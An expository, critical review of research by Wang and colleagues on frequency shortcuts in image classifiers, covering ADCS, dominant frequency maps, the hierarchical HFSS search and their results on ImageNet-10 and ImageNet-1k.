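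The stable entries also do not all mean the same thing. The table omits C3 because its entries are zero, apart from a loss of 0.4 points in one case. By design, the filter always keeps C3's band, so its images barely change.

C1 may have kept its score in the first two datasets without a shortcut. In those datasets, the filter leaves C1 images with only B4, the band from which the sampling rule draws least. *Frequency Analysis of Neural Network*, an undated University of Twente poster by the paper's first author, reports that in experiments with AlexNet on datasets of the same design, the networks answered C1 when an image had no special characteristics. If C1 is the default answer, a nearly empty C1 image will get the right label without any shortcut. In the fourth dataset, the filter leaves C1 with B1, where the sampling rule puts much of the content, and the default no longer helps. The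 ResNet18, AlexNet and VGG16 mostly misclassified these images as C2, while the ResNet9 misclassified them as C0.

The class definitions mean that two bands can be enough to identify C2. Its images contain C3's band, unlike those of C0 and C1, and at least one other band, unlike those of C3. A network that checked only for C3's band and any other band would classify C2 correctly and pass the band-stop test. Calling this a shortcut assumes that the network should use the whole spectrum, which the task does not require. The losses in the third dataset suggest a different kind of rule. When only B3 and B4 are left, C2 images resemble those of C3, which contain only B3, and the four networks classified 26 to 32 per cent of C2's images as C3.

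The matrices also do not show how well the networks did before filtering. In the third dataset, the ResNet18's entry for C1 images assigned to C2 is −12.8. The percentage of images assigned to a class cannot fall below zero, so the network must already have mistaken at least 12.8% of the unfiltered C1 images for C2.

### Comparing the spectra of classes

Photographs have no assigned bands, so Wang and colleagues needed another way to find frequencies that distinguish a class. They introduced the accumulative difference of class-wise average spectrum (ADCS), which gives each class a value at each frequency:

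$$\mathrm{ADCS}^{c_i}(u,v)=\sum_{c_j\neq c_i}\mathrm{sign}\big(E_{c_i}(u,v)-E_{c_j}(u,v)\big)$$

$$E_{c_i}(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X^i|}\sum_{x\in X^i}|F_x(u,v)|$$

$X^i$ is the set of images in class $c_i$, and $E_{c_i}(u,v)$ is their average amplitude at frequency $(u,v)$. The sign is +1 for a positive difference, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. ADCS is the number of classes with a weaker average amplitude than $c_i$ at that frequency, minus the number with a stronger one. With ten classes, it ranges from −9 to 9. For colour images, Wang and colleagues compute it for each channel and average the three results.

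An extreme ADCS value means that a class ranks first or last in amplitude at a frequency, possibly by a tiny margin. For example, three classes of eight-pixel rows could be strong stripes (7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5), faint stripes (6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5) and plain grey (5 everywhere). Their amplitudes at frequency 2 are 8, 4 and 0, so their ADCS values are 2, 0 and −2. These values would not change if the strong stripes faded until their amplitude was 4.1. ADCS also doesn't measure how much the images within each class vary.

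ADCS takes the amplitude of each image before averaging, so unlike the class averages in the linear theory of Pinson and colleagues, it can register a texture whose position varies from image to image.

The measure leaves out phase on the grounds that networks depend on amplitude when they classify. Results from Ricci and colleagues support this choice for early training, as their small network used amplitude before phase. But networks can also learn when amplitude carries no class information. When Ricci and colleagues gave all the training images in a ten-class version of ImageNet the same average spectrum, which would make every ADCS value zero, a ResNet18 still learned to classify them.

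### Humming birds and zebras

On ImageNet-10, two classes stood out. Humming birds had lower average amplitudes than other classes across almost the whole spectrum, and zebras had higher ones at middle and high frequencies. (A passing remark in the supplement attributes high energy at high frequencies to humming birds, which contradicts the main text.)

To see whether these differences affected training, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and tested it repeatedly during the first 1,200 iterations on two filtered versions of the test images, one with the lower half of the bands and one with the upper half. Precision was generally higher for zebras than for other classes, and recall was generally higher for hummingbirds. They conclude that the network learned these two classes faster than the rest.

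Each of those rates is weak evidence alone. A network can achieve high precision for zebras by labelling only the clearest cases as zebras. Filtering complicates recall for humming birds, because it removes amplitude from every image and so makes all the classes more like humming birds. A network that used a weak spectrum to identify humming birds would recognise most of them but also mislabel many other pictures. The F1-score would have exposed either pattern, but Wang and colleagues used it only for the artificial datasets. The supplementary results for a ResNet50 and a VGG16 are more persuasive, since both precision and recall were generally higher for the two classes. However, all these tests used filtered photographs, so they do not establish when the networks began to recognise zebras and humming birds in unfiltered ones.

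Siamese cats and container ships, like humming birds and zebras, had distinctive spectra. Siamese cats had more energy than other classes at low frequencies. Container ships had more at the frequencies that make up horizontal and vertical lines, and very little at high ones. Wang and colleagues do not single out either class as one that was learned early, so a distinctive spectrum may not be enough for early learning.

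The similarity between classes also affects what networks learn first. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) followed several networks as they learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Early in training, the networks came close to their final accuracy on broad categories while still confusing many of the individual classes. Their accuracy on random groupings of the same sizes did not approach its final level as early. ADCS gives every other class equal weight, so it cannot show whether a class differs from closely related classes or only from distant ones.

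Wang and colleagues caution against using ADCS directly to predict which class a network will learn first. They recommend it for analysing a dataset's frequency characteristics and leave open whether a given characteristic leads to a shortcut. ADCS depends only on the images and their labels, so it is the same for every network trained on them, including one that ignores the frequencies ADCS highlights.

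## Finding a class's dominant frequencies by removing one at a time

To find out which frequencies a network uses, Wang and colleagues (2023) deleted each frequency in turn from the images of one class and measured how much the loss rose each time. The frequencies whose removal raised the loss most make up the class's dominant frequency map (DFM).

Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) used a similar strategy in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They divided the spectrum into separate discs and measured how much each one mattered to a network. Deleting single frequencies can distinguish a horizontal stripe from a vertical one of the same width, which the discs can't do because each combines waves of every direction.

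### The procedure

For one trained network and one class c, the method has six steps.

1. Run the images of the class through the network and record the average loss.
2. Set one frequency (u, v) to zero in all three colour channels of each image, transform back, and record the average loss again.
3. Restore that frequency and repeat step 2 with the next one, until every frequency has had a turn.
4. Rank the frequencies by how much their removal raised the loss.
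5. Mark the top 1%, 5% or 10% of the ranking in a grid of ones and zeros. This grid is the DFM.
6. Filter the whole test set with this map, including the images of the other classes, and compute the TPR and FPR for class c.

Wang and colleagues describe the ranking in words. As a formula, the score of a frequency is

$$s_c(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\Big[L\big(x^{-(u,v)}\big)-L(x)\Big]$$

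where $X_c$ is the set of images of the class, L(x) is the loss on image x, and $x^{-(u,v)}$ is the same image without frequency (u, v).

The ranking uses the loss because accuracy is too coarse. With 50 images, accuracy moves in steps of two percentage points, and deleting one of 50,176 frequencies will rarely change a single answer. The loss also changes with the model's confidence. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.99 to 0.98, the answer stays the same but the loss doubles, from about 0.01 to 0.02.

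The 2023 paper does not discuss the mirrored pairs of frequencies, but they should make little difference to the ranking. Deleting one member of a pair and discarding the imaginary part halves the wave's amplitude. In the row 7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5, deleting either frequency 2 or frequency 6 leaves 6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, so both get the same score. The 2023 method may have deleted frequencies in groups larger than a pair. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, give the resolution of the 2023 maps as patches of 2 by 2 frequencies. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 12,544 such patches.

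A frequency's score depends on its strength in the images as well as on how the network uses it, because deleting a stronger frequency changes the image more. The zero frequency is the extreme case, since deleting it removes the average brightness. Strength may also help explain why Wang and colleagues' 1% maps mark mainly the frequencies of horizontal and vertical lines. Photographs tend to be strong at these frequencies, partly because the Fourier transform treats an image as a tile that repeats in all directions, so any mismatch between opposite edges acts like a horizontal or vertical line. These frequencies could therefore rank high for every class. Wang and colleagues show the ten classes' maps side by side but do not measure how much they overlap.

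The paper also does not specify whether the images for the ranking came from the training set or the test set. If the ranking and the TPR used the same 50 test images, the TPR will be somewhat too high, because the map is fitted to those images.

### Cumulative deletion in the 2022 method

The previous year's workshop paper, *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, also removed frequencies one at a time but did not always restore them. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) describe this older algorithm in *DFM-X*, where they use its maps to alter training images. The algorithm removes a frequency from the test images of a class. If performance drops by more than a set threshold, it restores the frequency. Otherwise it leaves the frequency out permanently and tests the next one on the reduced images. The frequencies that remain at the end form the map. For *DFM-X*, the researchers also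 required that performance on images with only these frequencies stay within 30% of the normal level.

The 2023 study criticises the older algorithm because its result depends heavily on the order in which it removes frequencies. For example, the eight-pixel row 8, 4, 4, 4, 8, 4, 4, 4 has an amplitude of 8 at both frequency 2 and frequency 4. Suppose a network answers "striped" whenever the amplitude at either frequency exceeds 4. If the program starts with frequency 2 (and its partner, 6), it deletes both, because the answer remains correct. It then has to keep frequency 4, because deleting that too would change the answer. If it starts with frequency 4, it deletes that one and keeps 2 and 6. The two orders give maps with no frequency in common.

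The 2023 method restores each frequency before it tests the next, so the order makes no difference. But in this example it misses both frequency 2 and frequency 4. Deleting either one does no harm while the other is present, so both score zero, the same as frequency 1, which the row does not contain. In a real network, deleting either one would probably raise the loss a little, so redundancy would lower a frequency's rank without reducing its score to zero.

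Cumulative deletion, with a limit on the total drop in performance, ends with a set of frequencies that is enough for the network. A ranking based on separate deletions does not guarantee this, because it measures how much each frequency matters while all the others are present. The 2023 method therefore needs step 6, which tests whether the top-ranked frequencies are enough by themselves.

### ResNet18 on ten classes

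The table gives the results for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet-10. Each row uses the map of its own class, with 5% of the frequencies.

| Class | TPR, whole images | TPR, 5% kept | FPR, 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Wagon | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Humming bird | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Siamese cat | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| Ox | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.031 |
| Golden retriever | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
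| Tailed frog | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Zebra | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.118 |
| Container ship | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.189 |
| Trailer truck | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

For six of the ten classes, the network recognised at most 7 of the 50 filtered images. It never predicted "wagon" for images filtered with the wagon map, although it recognised 40 of the 50 wagons when the images were unfiltered. So 5% of the frequencies is generally not enough for this network to recognise a class.

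Wang and colleagues conclude that the network uses frequency shortcuts for zebras and container ships. Their reason is that both classes have a higher TPR and FPR than the others, but this is true only of the FPR. Siamese cats have the same TPR as zebras and a much higher one than container ships.

The FPR matters here because a network that predicted "zebra" for any badly degraded image would classify nearly all the filtered zebras correctly. On images filtered with the zebra map, the network predicted "zebra" 93 times and was right 40 times. With the siamese cat map, it predicted "siamese cat" 56 times and was right 40 times. With the container ship map, it predicted "container ship" 112 times and was right only 27 times. The network recognised as many images from the cat's frequencies as from the zebra's, with less than a third of the false positives.

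The criterion determines whether this makes the siamese cat a stronger or a weaker case. In 2023, Wang and colleagues looked for high values of both rates, so they left the cat out. In the supplement, they suggested setting thresholds to automate the decision but gave no values. In their 2025 paper, they used the TPR alone, with a threshold of 0.6. Siamese cats and zebras meet that threshold, but container ships, with a TPR of 0.54, do not.

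The two criteria reflect different ideas of what a shortcut does. The TPR shows whether a few frequencies are enough for the network to recognise the class, and the siamese cat is one of the two best examples of this. The FPR shows whether those frequencies lead the network to the same answer when the object is absent, and the container ship is the best example of that. The 2023 criterion favours maps that separate the classes poorly, because at a given TPR, a higher FPR means the remaining frequencies carry less information about the class. Neither rate shows whether the network ignores other features when they are available.

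A high FPR also has two possible explanations. The frequencies in the map may cause the network to assign images of other things to the class, as Wang and colleagues believe, or the network may assign many heavily filtered images to that class, whichever frequencies they retain. To tell which is right, one could filter the images with another class's map, or with a random map of the same size, and count how often the network still classifies them as "container ship". The 2023 paper does not report such a comparison.

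The small test set adds further uncertainty. With 27 of 50 images classified correctly, a 95% confidence interval for the container ship's TPR runs from about 0.40 to 0.67, which includes the 2025 threshold. Wang and colleagues also do not report repeated training runs, so the results do not show how much these rates would vary between ResNet18s trained from different random initial weights.

### Larger networks and augmented training images

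Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and with three forms of data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied. AutoAugment applies combinations of standard operations, such as rotations and colour changes, that an automatic search found to work well. AugMix blends an image with several randomly altered copies of it. Stylized ImageNet (SIN) converts photographs to the style of other pictures, which replaces the textures of objects but largely preserves their shapes.

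The next table compares the three classes that stood out for the plain ResNet18. It gives the TPR first and the FPR second, again with 5% of the frequencies. Each network has its own maps.

| Network | Average TPR, whole images | Siamese cat | Zebra | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.036 | 0.80 / 0.118 | 0.54 / 0.189 |
| ResNet50 | 0.86 | 0.42 / 0.040 | 0.16 / 0.049 | 0.70 / 0.229 |
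| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.66 / 0.044 | 0.06 / 0.053 | 0.70 / 0.420 |
| ResNet18 + AutoAugment | 0.86 | 0.22 / 0.007 | 0.26 / 0.009 | 0.18 / 0.062 |
| ResNet18 + AugMix | 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.027 | 0.16 / 0.007 | 0.88 / 0.244 |
| ResNet18 + SIN | 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.547 | 0.06 / 0.002 | 0.06 / 0.062 |

The ResNet50 recognised far fewer zebras from its map than the ResNet18 did, but more container ships. For airliners, its TPR was 0.54 and its FPR 0.22, compared with 0.08 and 0.004 for the ResNet18. Wang and colleagues interpret this as one shortcut weakened and another gained, and conclude that larger models cannot necessarily avoid shortcuts. The figures support that cautious conclusion, but they are weak evidence about the effect of size itself. The ResNet50 was less accurate than the ResNet18 on whole images, which suggests that it did not make good use of its extra layers on such a small dataset. VGG16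 also differs from the ResNets in design as well as size.

The drop for zebras is ambiguous, too. The ResNet50 may need more of the spectrum to recognise a zebra. Or several groups of frequencies might each be sufficient on their own, so removing one frequency at a time would give all of them low scores and the map would miss them.

AutoAugment had the broadest effect. When Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the frequencies, no class had a TPR above 0.26, but at 10% the TPR rose to 0.64 for zebras and 0.66 for siamese cats. AutoAugment therefore seems to have made the network need more frequencies for these classes, though still not most of the spectrum. The network's average TPR on whole images also fell by about six percentage points.

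AugMix reduced the TPR for zebras from 0.80 to 0.16 but raised it for container ships from 0.54 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues report this as mitigating the shortcut for zebras and worsening it for container ships. At 10%, the AugMix network recognised 34 of the 50 zebras and mistook only one of the 450 other images for a zebra. This would count as a shortcut by the 2025 threshold, but not by the 2023 criterion, because the FPR is almost zero.

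With SIN, the network recognised hardly any zebras or container ships from their maps, but it recognised 49 of 50 siamese cats. It also mistook 246 of the 450 other images for siamese cats. Wang and colleagues call this a shape-based shortcut. In the supplement, they note that the networks rely more on low frequencies for siamese cats, a class that already had more energy at low frequencies than the others. Since SIN replaces the textures of objects, it makes sense for the network to rely more on broad outlines. The result shows that making a network less dependent on texture does not necessarily make it use more of the spectrum.

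The choice of criterion also affects the results for these networks. At 5%, a TPR threshold of 0.6 would exclude airliner for ResNet50, which Wang and colleagues counted as a shortcut in 2023. It would add siamese cat for VGG16 and golden retriever for the SIN network, which has a TPR of exactly 0.60. The two criteria agree on several cases, including container ship for ResNet50, VGG16 and the AugMix network.

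### Keeping 1% or 10% of the frequencies

The supplement to the 2023 paper repeats the test with smaller and larger maps. A 1% map keeps about 500 frequencies, or 250 separate waves. The table shows how much some of the results change, with the TPR first and the FPR second.

| Network and class | 1% kept | 5% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, siamese cat | 0.84 / 0.113 | 0.80 / 0.036 | 0.92 / 0.056 |
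| ResNet18, zebra | 0.38 / 0.082 | 0.80 / 0.118 | 0.90 / 0.116 |
| ResNet18, container ship | 0.40 / 0.147 | 0.54 / 0.189 | 0.84 / 0.231 |
| ResNet18 + AugMix, container ship | 0.94 / 0.640 | 0.88 / 0.244 | 0.90 / 0.198 |
| VGG16, ox | 0.76 / 0.356 | 0.22 / 0.149 | 0.10 / 0.113 |
| ResNet18 + SIN, ox | 0.74 / 0.402 | 0.06 / 0.051 | 0.94 / 0.387 |

Wang and colleagues accept the plain ResNet18's results for zebras at a map size of 5% as evidence of a shortcut. Its results for siamese cats at 1% are very close to these, so the siamese cat class meets their criterion at 1% but fails it at another map size.

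The AugMix network gave the most extreme result for container ships. From 1% of the frequencies, it recognised 47 of the 50 ships but also assigned 288 of the 450 other images to that class. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards a small set of frequencies. However, only 14% of the images it labelled "container ship" were ships, compared with 10% if it had given every image that label. Adding frequencies left the TPR about the same and reduced the FPR from 0.64 to 0.198, so the extra frequencies mainly helped the network reject images of other classes.

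This result could also mean that the AugMix network answers "container ship" for most nearly empty images. The published rates allow a partial check. If a network gave the same answer to an image whichever 1% of the frequencies remained, each test image could count towards only one class, and the answers counted in the ten rows, one for each class's map, would add up to exactly 500. For the AugMix network they add up to 488, which is close enough to leave this explanation open.

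The total is very different for the SIN network. It predicted "golden retriever" 256 times on images filtered with the retriever map, "siamese cat" 233 times with the cat map, and "ox" 218 times with the ox map. These three counts alone add up to 707, so the network's prediction for some of the same images must have changed with the map. This is good evidence that the maps can shift a network's predictions towards particular classes. It does not establish how many classes have their own frequencies, or whether a network would rely on the same frequencies in an unfiltered image.

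Some results change with map size in ways that are hard to reconcile with stable reliance on one small set of frequencies. Wang and colleagues count VGG16's result for oxen at 1% as a shortcut. With the 1% map, the network recognised 38 of the 50 oxen. The 5% map contains all the same frequencies plus the next most important ones, but with it the network recognised only 11. The SIN network's TPR for oxen fell from 0.74 to 0.06 and then rose to 0.94 as the maps grew. For siamese cats and container ships, by contrast, several networks kept a high TPR as the maps grew from 5% to 10%.

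A likely reason for the swings is that the ranking and the test use very different images. The ranking removes one small component from an image at a time, while the test removes at least 90% of the components, leaving images unlike anything the network saw in training. A frequency that helps the network recognize an ox in an almost complete picture may have a different effect when only a few hundred other frequencies remain.

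Wang and colleagues nonetheless find similar shortcuts at 5% and 10%. They write that, at 10%, every network except the one with AutoAugment had high rates for container ships, but their figures show that the SIN network was also an exception, with a TPR of 0.08 and an FPR of 0.067. The other four networks had TPRs between 0.82 and 0.90. The container ship is therefore the most consistent case across networks, although it narrowly misses the 2025 threshold for the plain ResNet18 at 5%.

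### Do shortcuts transfer to a vision transformer?

If a shortcut comes from the data, networks of different designs might learn the same one. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B, the base-sized version of the vision transformer, on ImageNet-10. They filtered the test images with the 5% maps from the ResNet18 trained with SIN. On these images, the transformer had a TPR of 0.82 and an FPR of 0.22 for siamese cats, and a TPR of 0.92 and an FPR of 0.247 for container ships. They concluded that the transformer could exploit the shortcuts the ResNet18 had learned.

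That conclusion needs a comparison with the ResNet18's results on the same filtered images, which the paper reports in a separate table. The figures below again give the TPR first, then the FPR.

| Class | ResNet18 + SIN, source of the maps | ViT-B, same maps |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.46 / 0.127 | 0.34 / 0.193 |
| Siamese cat | 0.98 / 0.547 | 0.82 / 0.220 |
| Ox | 0.06 / 0.051 | 0.44 / 0.080 |
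| Golden retriever | 0.60 / 0.082 | 0.72 / 0.058 |
| Zebra | 0.06 / 0.002 | 0.46 / 0.029 |
| Container ship | 0.06 / 0.062 | 0.92 / 0.247 |
| Trailer truck | 0.10 / 0.013 | 0.60 / 0.033 |

The container ship result cannot be a transferred shortcut, because the ResNet18 had no shortcut for that class by either criterion. It recognised only 3 of the 50 ships from its own map. The transformer recognised 46 from the same map, so it evidently made use of these frequencies in a way the ResNet18 did not.

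One possible explanation is that photographs of container ships have unusually high amplitudes at the frequencies of horizontal and vertical lines. Most of the other networks recognised ships from small maps of their own. SIN may have made the ResNet18 less able to identify ships from those lines alone, although some of the lines' frequencies still ranked high in its map. The transformer could then have learned to use those frequencies independently. This would fit the broader claim that shortcuts come from the data, but it would not be evidence of transfer.

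The siamese cat is a more plausible candidate because both networks recognised most of the cats and mistook many other images for them. The golden retriever, which Wang and colleagues do not mention, may be another if TPR is the only criterion, since both networks reached at least 0.60.

Even the cat result has other possible explanations. The transformer may classify heavily filtered images more accurately in general, since it had a higher TPR than the ResNet18 for eight of the ten classes, by wide margins for oxen, zebras, ships and trucks. The cat map might also keep enough low frequencies to show a blurred outline of the animal, which many networks could recognise without sharing a particular shortcut. A stronger test would compare this map with random maps of the same size and a similar balance of low and high frequencies. It would also compute the transformer's own map for siamese cats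 and measure its overlap with the ResNet18's.

### Joint effects and cost

Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise single-frequency removal because it misses the joint effects of frequencies. Redundancy is likely to be common in photographs because a small object affects a broad range of neighbouring frequencies, so removing one leaves much of the same information in the others. Fixing the map's size can also leave useless frequencies in it, for example when three frequencies help only together and the cut-off admits just two of them.

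Even with these errors, if a network recognises a class from a DFM, those frequencies are enough for it to do so. If it does not, another set of the same size might still be enough, so the zeros for wagons do not rule out a frequency shortcut for that class. Wang and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that the data may contain no shortcuts for some classes, but their method cannot distinguish this from a failed search.

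Work on single images gives some reason to expect that small sets of frequencies are sufficient more often than the class maps suggest. *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022) reports that masks that kept only a few class-specific frequencies did not change performance at all, although the filtered images were unrecognisable and had texture-like patterns. But a DFM must work for every image of a class, which is a stricter requirement than working for one image. Two zebras at different distances from the camera have stripes at different spatial frequencies, so a set that is enough for one may not be enough for the other.

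The number of network evaluations is the number of images multiplied by the number of frequencies, or patches of frequencies, to delete. ImageNet-10, with 50 images in each class and 12,544 patches, requires about 6.3 million evaluations, and 1,000 classes with 50 images each would require about 627 million. At 1,000 images a second, testing one trained network would take less than two hours for ImageNet-10 and about a week for the 1,000 classes. Doubling the height and width of the images would quadruple the number of patches of the same size and roughly quadruple the work per image in a convolutional network, so the total computation would grow about 16-fold. The 2025 paper calls existing methods impractical for models trained on large datasets.

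## Searching for sets of frequencies that suffice together

Removing frequencies one at a time cannot show which ones work together, and it is slow on large datasets. In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced the hierarchical frequency shortcut search (HFSS) to solve both problems. The search deletes most of the spectrum at once, measures how well the network classifies what is left, and repeats this with thousands of different masks. For each class, it returns the mask that gave the lowest loss.

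No program could try every mask, because the spectrum of a 224 by 224 pixel image contains 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 frequencies, and the number of ways to choose 5% of them has more than 1,000 digits. HFSS therefore starts with large blocks of the spectrum and gradually narrows them down.

### From large blocks to small ones

For one trained network, each stage has five steps.

1. Divide the spectrum into square patches. In the first stage these are 56 by 56 frequencies, which gives a grid of 4 by 4 patches.
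2. Draw 60% of the patches at random to form a mask, and repeat this until there are B masks.
3. Filter a sample of training images from all classes with each mask, run them through the network, and record the average loss for every class.
4. For each class, keep the few masks with the lowest loss.
5. Move to smaller patches, and draw each new mask from inside one of the masks just kept.

After the last stage, the best mask for each class becomes its DFM. In symbols, the score of a mask M for class c is

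$$\ell_c(M)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}L\big(x^{M}\big)$$

where $X_c$ is the set of sampled images of the class and $x^M$ is image x rebuilt from only the frequencies in M. A low score is good. The 2023 method measured the damage done by deleting one frequency from an otherwise complete image, whereas this score measures how well the network manages with only the frequencies in the mask.

Each stage keeps about 60% of what the previous stage left, so a fraction of about 0.6^s remains after s stages. The settings for ImageNet-1k were as follows.

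| Stage | Patch size | Masks tried (B) | Share of the spectrum left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 500 | 60% |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 500 | 36% |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 500 | 21.6% |
| 4 | 8 × 8 | 1,000 | 13.0% |
| 5 | 4 × 4 | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| 6 | 2 × 2 | 2,000 | 4.7% |

The final masks hold about 2,340 of the 50,176 frequencies, close to the size of the 5% maps from 2023. For the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10, four stages with patches of 8, 4, 2 and 1 should leave 13% of the frequencies. Wang and colleagues report about 15%, possibly because they also include overlapping patches, offset from the main grid, so that a useful group of frequencies is not always split by a patch border.

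The search never restores a discarded block. Without the overlapping patches, every first-stage mask would leave about six of the 16 blocks empty, so HFSS could not find a set that needed frequencies from all 16. The paper does not discuss the mirrored pairs of frequencies. If the program draws patches without their mirror images, many waves in the filtered image will have only half their normal amplitude. The image could then contain up to twice as many separate waves as one filtered with a 2023 map of the same size, because the 2023 ranking gives both members of a pair the same score.

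### Cost and thoroughness

On one graphics processor, HFSS took 220 hours, or about nine days, to search a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet-1k. Wang and colleagues estimate that single-frequency removal would take 8,500 hours, or 354 days. They extrapolated from ImageNet-10, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, they report 0.5 hours for HFSS and 7.5 hours for single-frequency removal.

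The number of network evaluations explains little of this saving. HFSS applies 5,500 masks to 50,000 sampled images, for a total of 275 million evaluations. Single-frequency removal would take 627 million on the same images, 2.3 times as many, but the reported times differ by a factor of 39. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to the hierarchical search and to computing losses for all classes in parallel. The older method could also compute its losses in parallel, since one pass through the images with a frequency removed gives the change in loss for every class. Some of the saving may therefore come from differences between the two programs or in the number of images each used.

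A more dependable advantage of HFSS is that the researcher chooses the number of masks. Wang and colleagues compared eleven settings on CIFAR-10, ranging from 70 to 15,000 masks in total, and ran each five times. The average TPR on filtered images rose with the number of masks and then levelled off. The search with 70 masks took about 1/200 as long as the longest search. It found most of the same classes when the TPR threshold was low, but missed many of the stronger cases.

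The last stage of the ImageNet-1k search uses 2,000 masks for 1,000 classes. If each class's best masks are equally likely to be the starting point for a new one, only about two masks descend from any given class's best, compared with about 800 at the same stage of the longest CIFAR-10 search. Wang and colleagues accept that their ImageNet-1k setting may miss some strong shortcuts, and that one of the three ResNet18 runs appears to have done so.

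### Comparison with single-frequency removal

The table gives the TPR for two networks trained on ImageNet-10, tested on images that keep about 5% of the frequencies.

| Class | ResNet18, one at a time | ResNet18, HFSS | ResNet50, one at a time | ResNet50, HFSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Wagon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Humming bird | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Siamese cat | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
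| Ox | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Golden retriever | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Tailed frog | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Zebra | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Container ship | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Trailer truck | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

With HFSS, six of the ResNet18's classes reach a TPR of 0.6, compared with two under the older method. The change is largest for the ox class, where the network recognised one of the 50 oxen using the 2023 map and 45 using the HFSS map. The 2023 search had therefore missed a set of frequencies, 5% of the total, from which the network could recognise oxen.

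HFSS also overturned a finding about larger networks by identifying a sufficient set of frequencies for the ResNet50 that the older method had missed. In 2023, Wang and colleagues took the ResNet50's low TPR for zebras as a sign that it had partly avoided the ResNet18's shortcut. With the HFSS map, the ResNet50 recognised 39 of the 50 zebras, slightly more than the ResNet18 did with its own map.

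HFSS does not always find the best set either. For zebras, the ResNet18 recognised 40 images with the 2023 map but only 35 with the HFSS map. HFSS may have missed the better set by chance in its sampling, because it discarded some blocks early, or because it chose masks by loss on training images, while the comparison uses accuracy on test images. For wagons, neither method found a useful set for either network, which makes it more likely that no small set is sufficient, although two failed searches do not prove it.

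HFSS's higher TPRs result partly from how it selects masks. It chooses masks that give low loss on heavily filtered images, which is almost what the test measures, while the older method ranks frequencies using nearly complete images. HFSS selects its masks on training images, so they are not fitted to the test images. The comparison is good evidence that HFSS is better at finding small sufficient sets. Whether a sufficient set is a shortcut depends on what else the network does with those frequencies.

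### Different frequencies, similar patterns

Because HFSS samples at random, two runs on the same network can return different masks. Wang and colleagues ran the search five times on CIFAR-10 and showed filtered images of aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships from each run. The frequencies differed between runs, but the textures looked alike. The aeroplane images, for example, had similar stripes running in different directions. Wang and colleagues concluded that a shortcut corresponds to a kind of spatial pattern, which different sets of frequencies can produce.

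For example, a network could label the eight-pixel row "striped" from either frequency 2 or frequency 4. A search over sets can return either one, and which it returns may depend on chance.

In photographs, neighbouring frequencies can also replace each other. For example, waves with 20 and 21 cycles across an image differ by only a tenth of a cycle over a tenth of its width, so they produce almost the same stripes within an object of that size.

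A DFM from HFSS is therefore only one of an unknown number of sufficient sets, so calling its frequencies "the" dominant frequencies of a class is misleading. Two networks with different maps may still use the same texture, and if a training method suppresses the frequencies in one map, the network may be able to use another set.

The evidence that the patterns are the same is weaker than the evidence that the frequencies differ, because Wang and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. Any image rebuilt from a small share of its frequencies consists of relatively few waves, so it is likely to look striped or textured whichever frequencies remain. Filtering the same aeroplane with random masks would show how much of the similarity comes from filtering alone. Measuring the overlap between the maps would also help. Two unrelated masks that each keep 15% of the spectrum should share about 15%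 of their frequencies by chance, so a much larger overlap would suggest that some frequencies are consistently selected.

### How many classes pass the threshold

Inspecting 1,000 classes individually would take too long, so Wang and colleagues use a threshold rule. A class c is subject to shortcuts at threshold t if

$$\mathrm{TPR}_c^{\mathrm{DFM}}>t$$

where the left side is the TPR on test images filtered with the class's own map. They vary t from 0.1 to 0.9 and treat a higher value as a sign of a stronger shortcut. In the ImageNet-10 results, they call a shortcut strong if the TPR is at least 0.6.

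For ImageNet-1k, they searched four networks that others had trained. One was the compact convolutional transformer (CCT), which processes an image with convolutional layers before passing it to a transformer. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes exceeded each threshold with the final maps.

| Network | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
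| ResNet18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 88 | 15 | 3 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 30 | 1 | 1 |

Even the low thresholds are far above chance, since random guessing among 1,000 classes would give a TPR of about 0.001. But strong cases are rare: at a threshold of 0.6, the rule selects 1.6% of classes for the ResNet18, compared with six of the ten classes on ImageNet-10. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that shortcut learning might be more severe on datasets with more classes. These counts don't support that suggestion, but they don't refute it, because the larger search used fewer masks per class and each image could be confused with many more classes.

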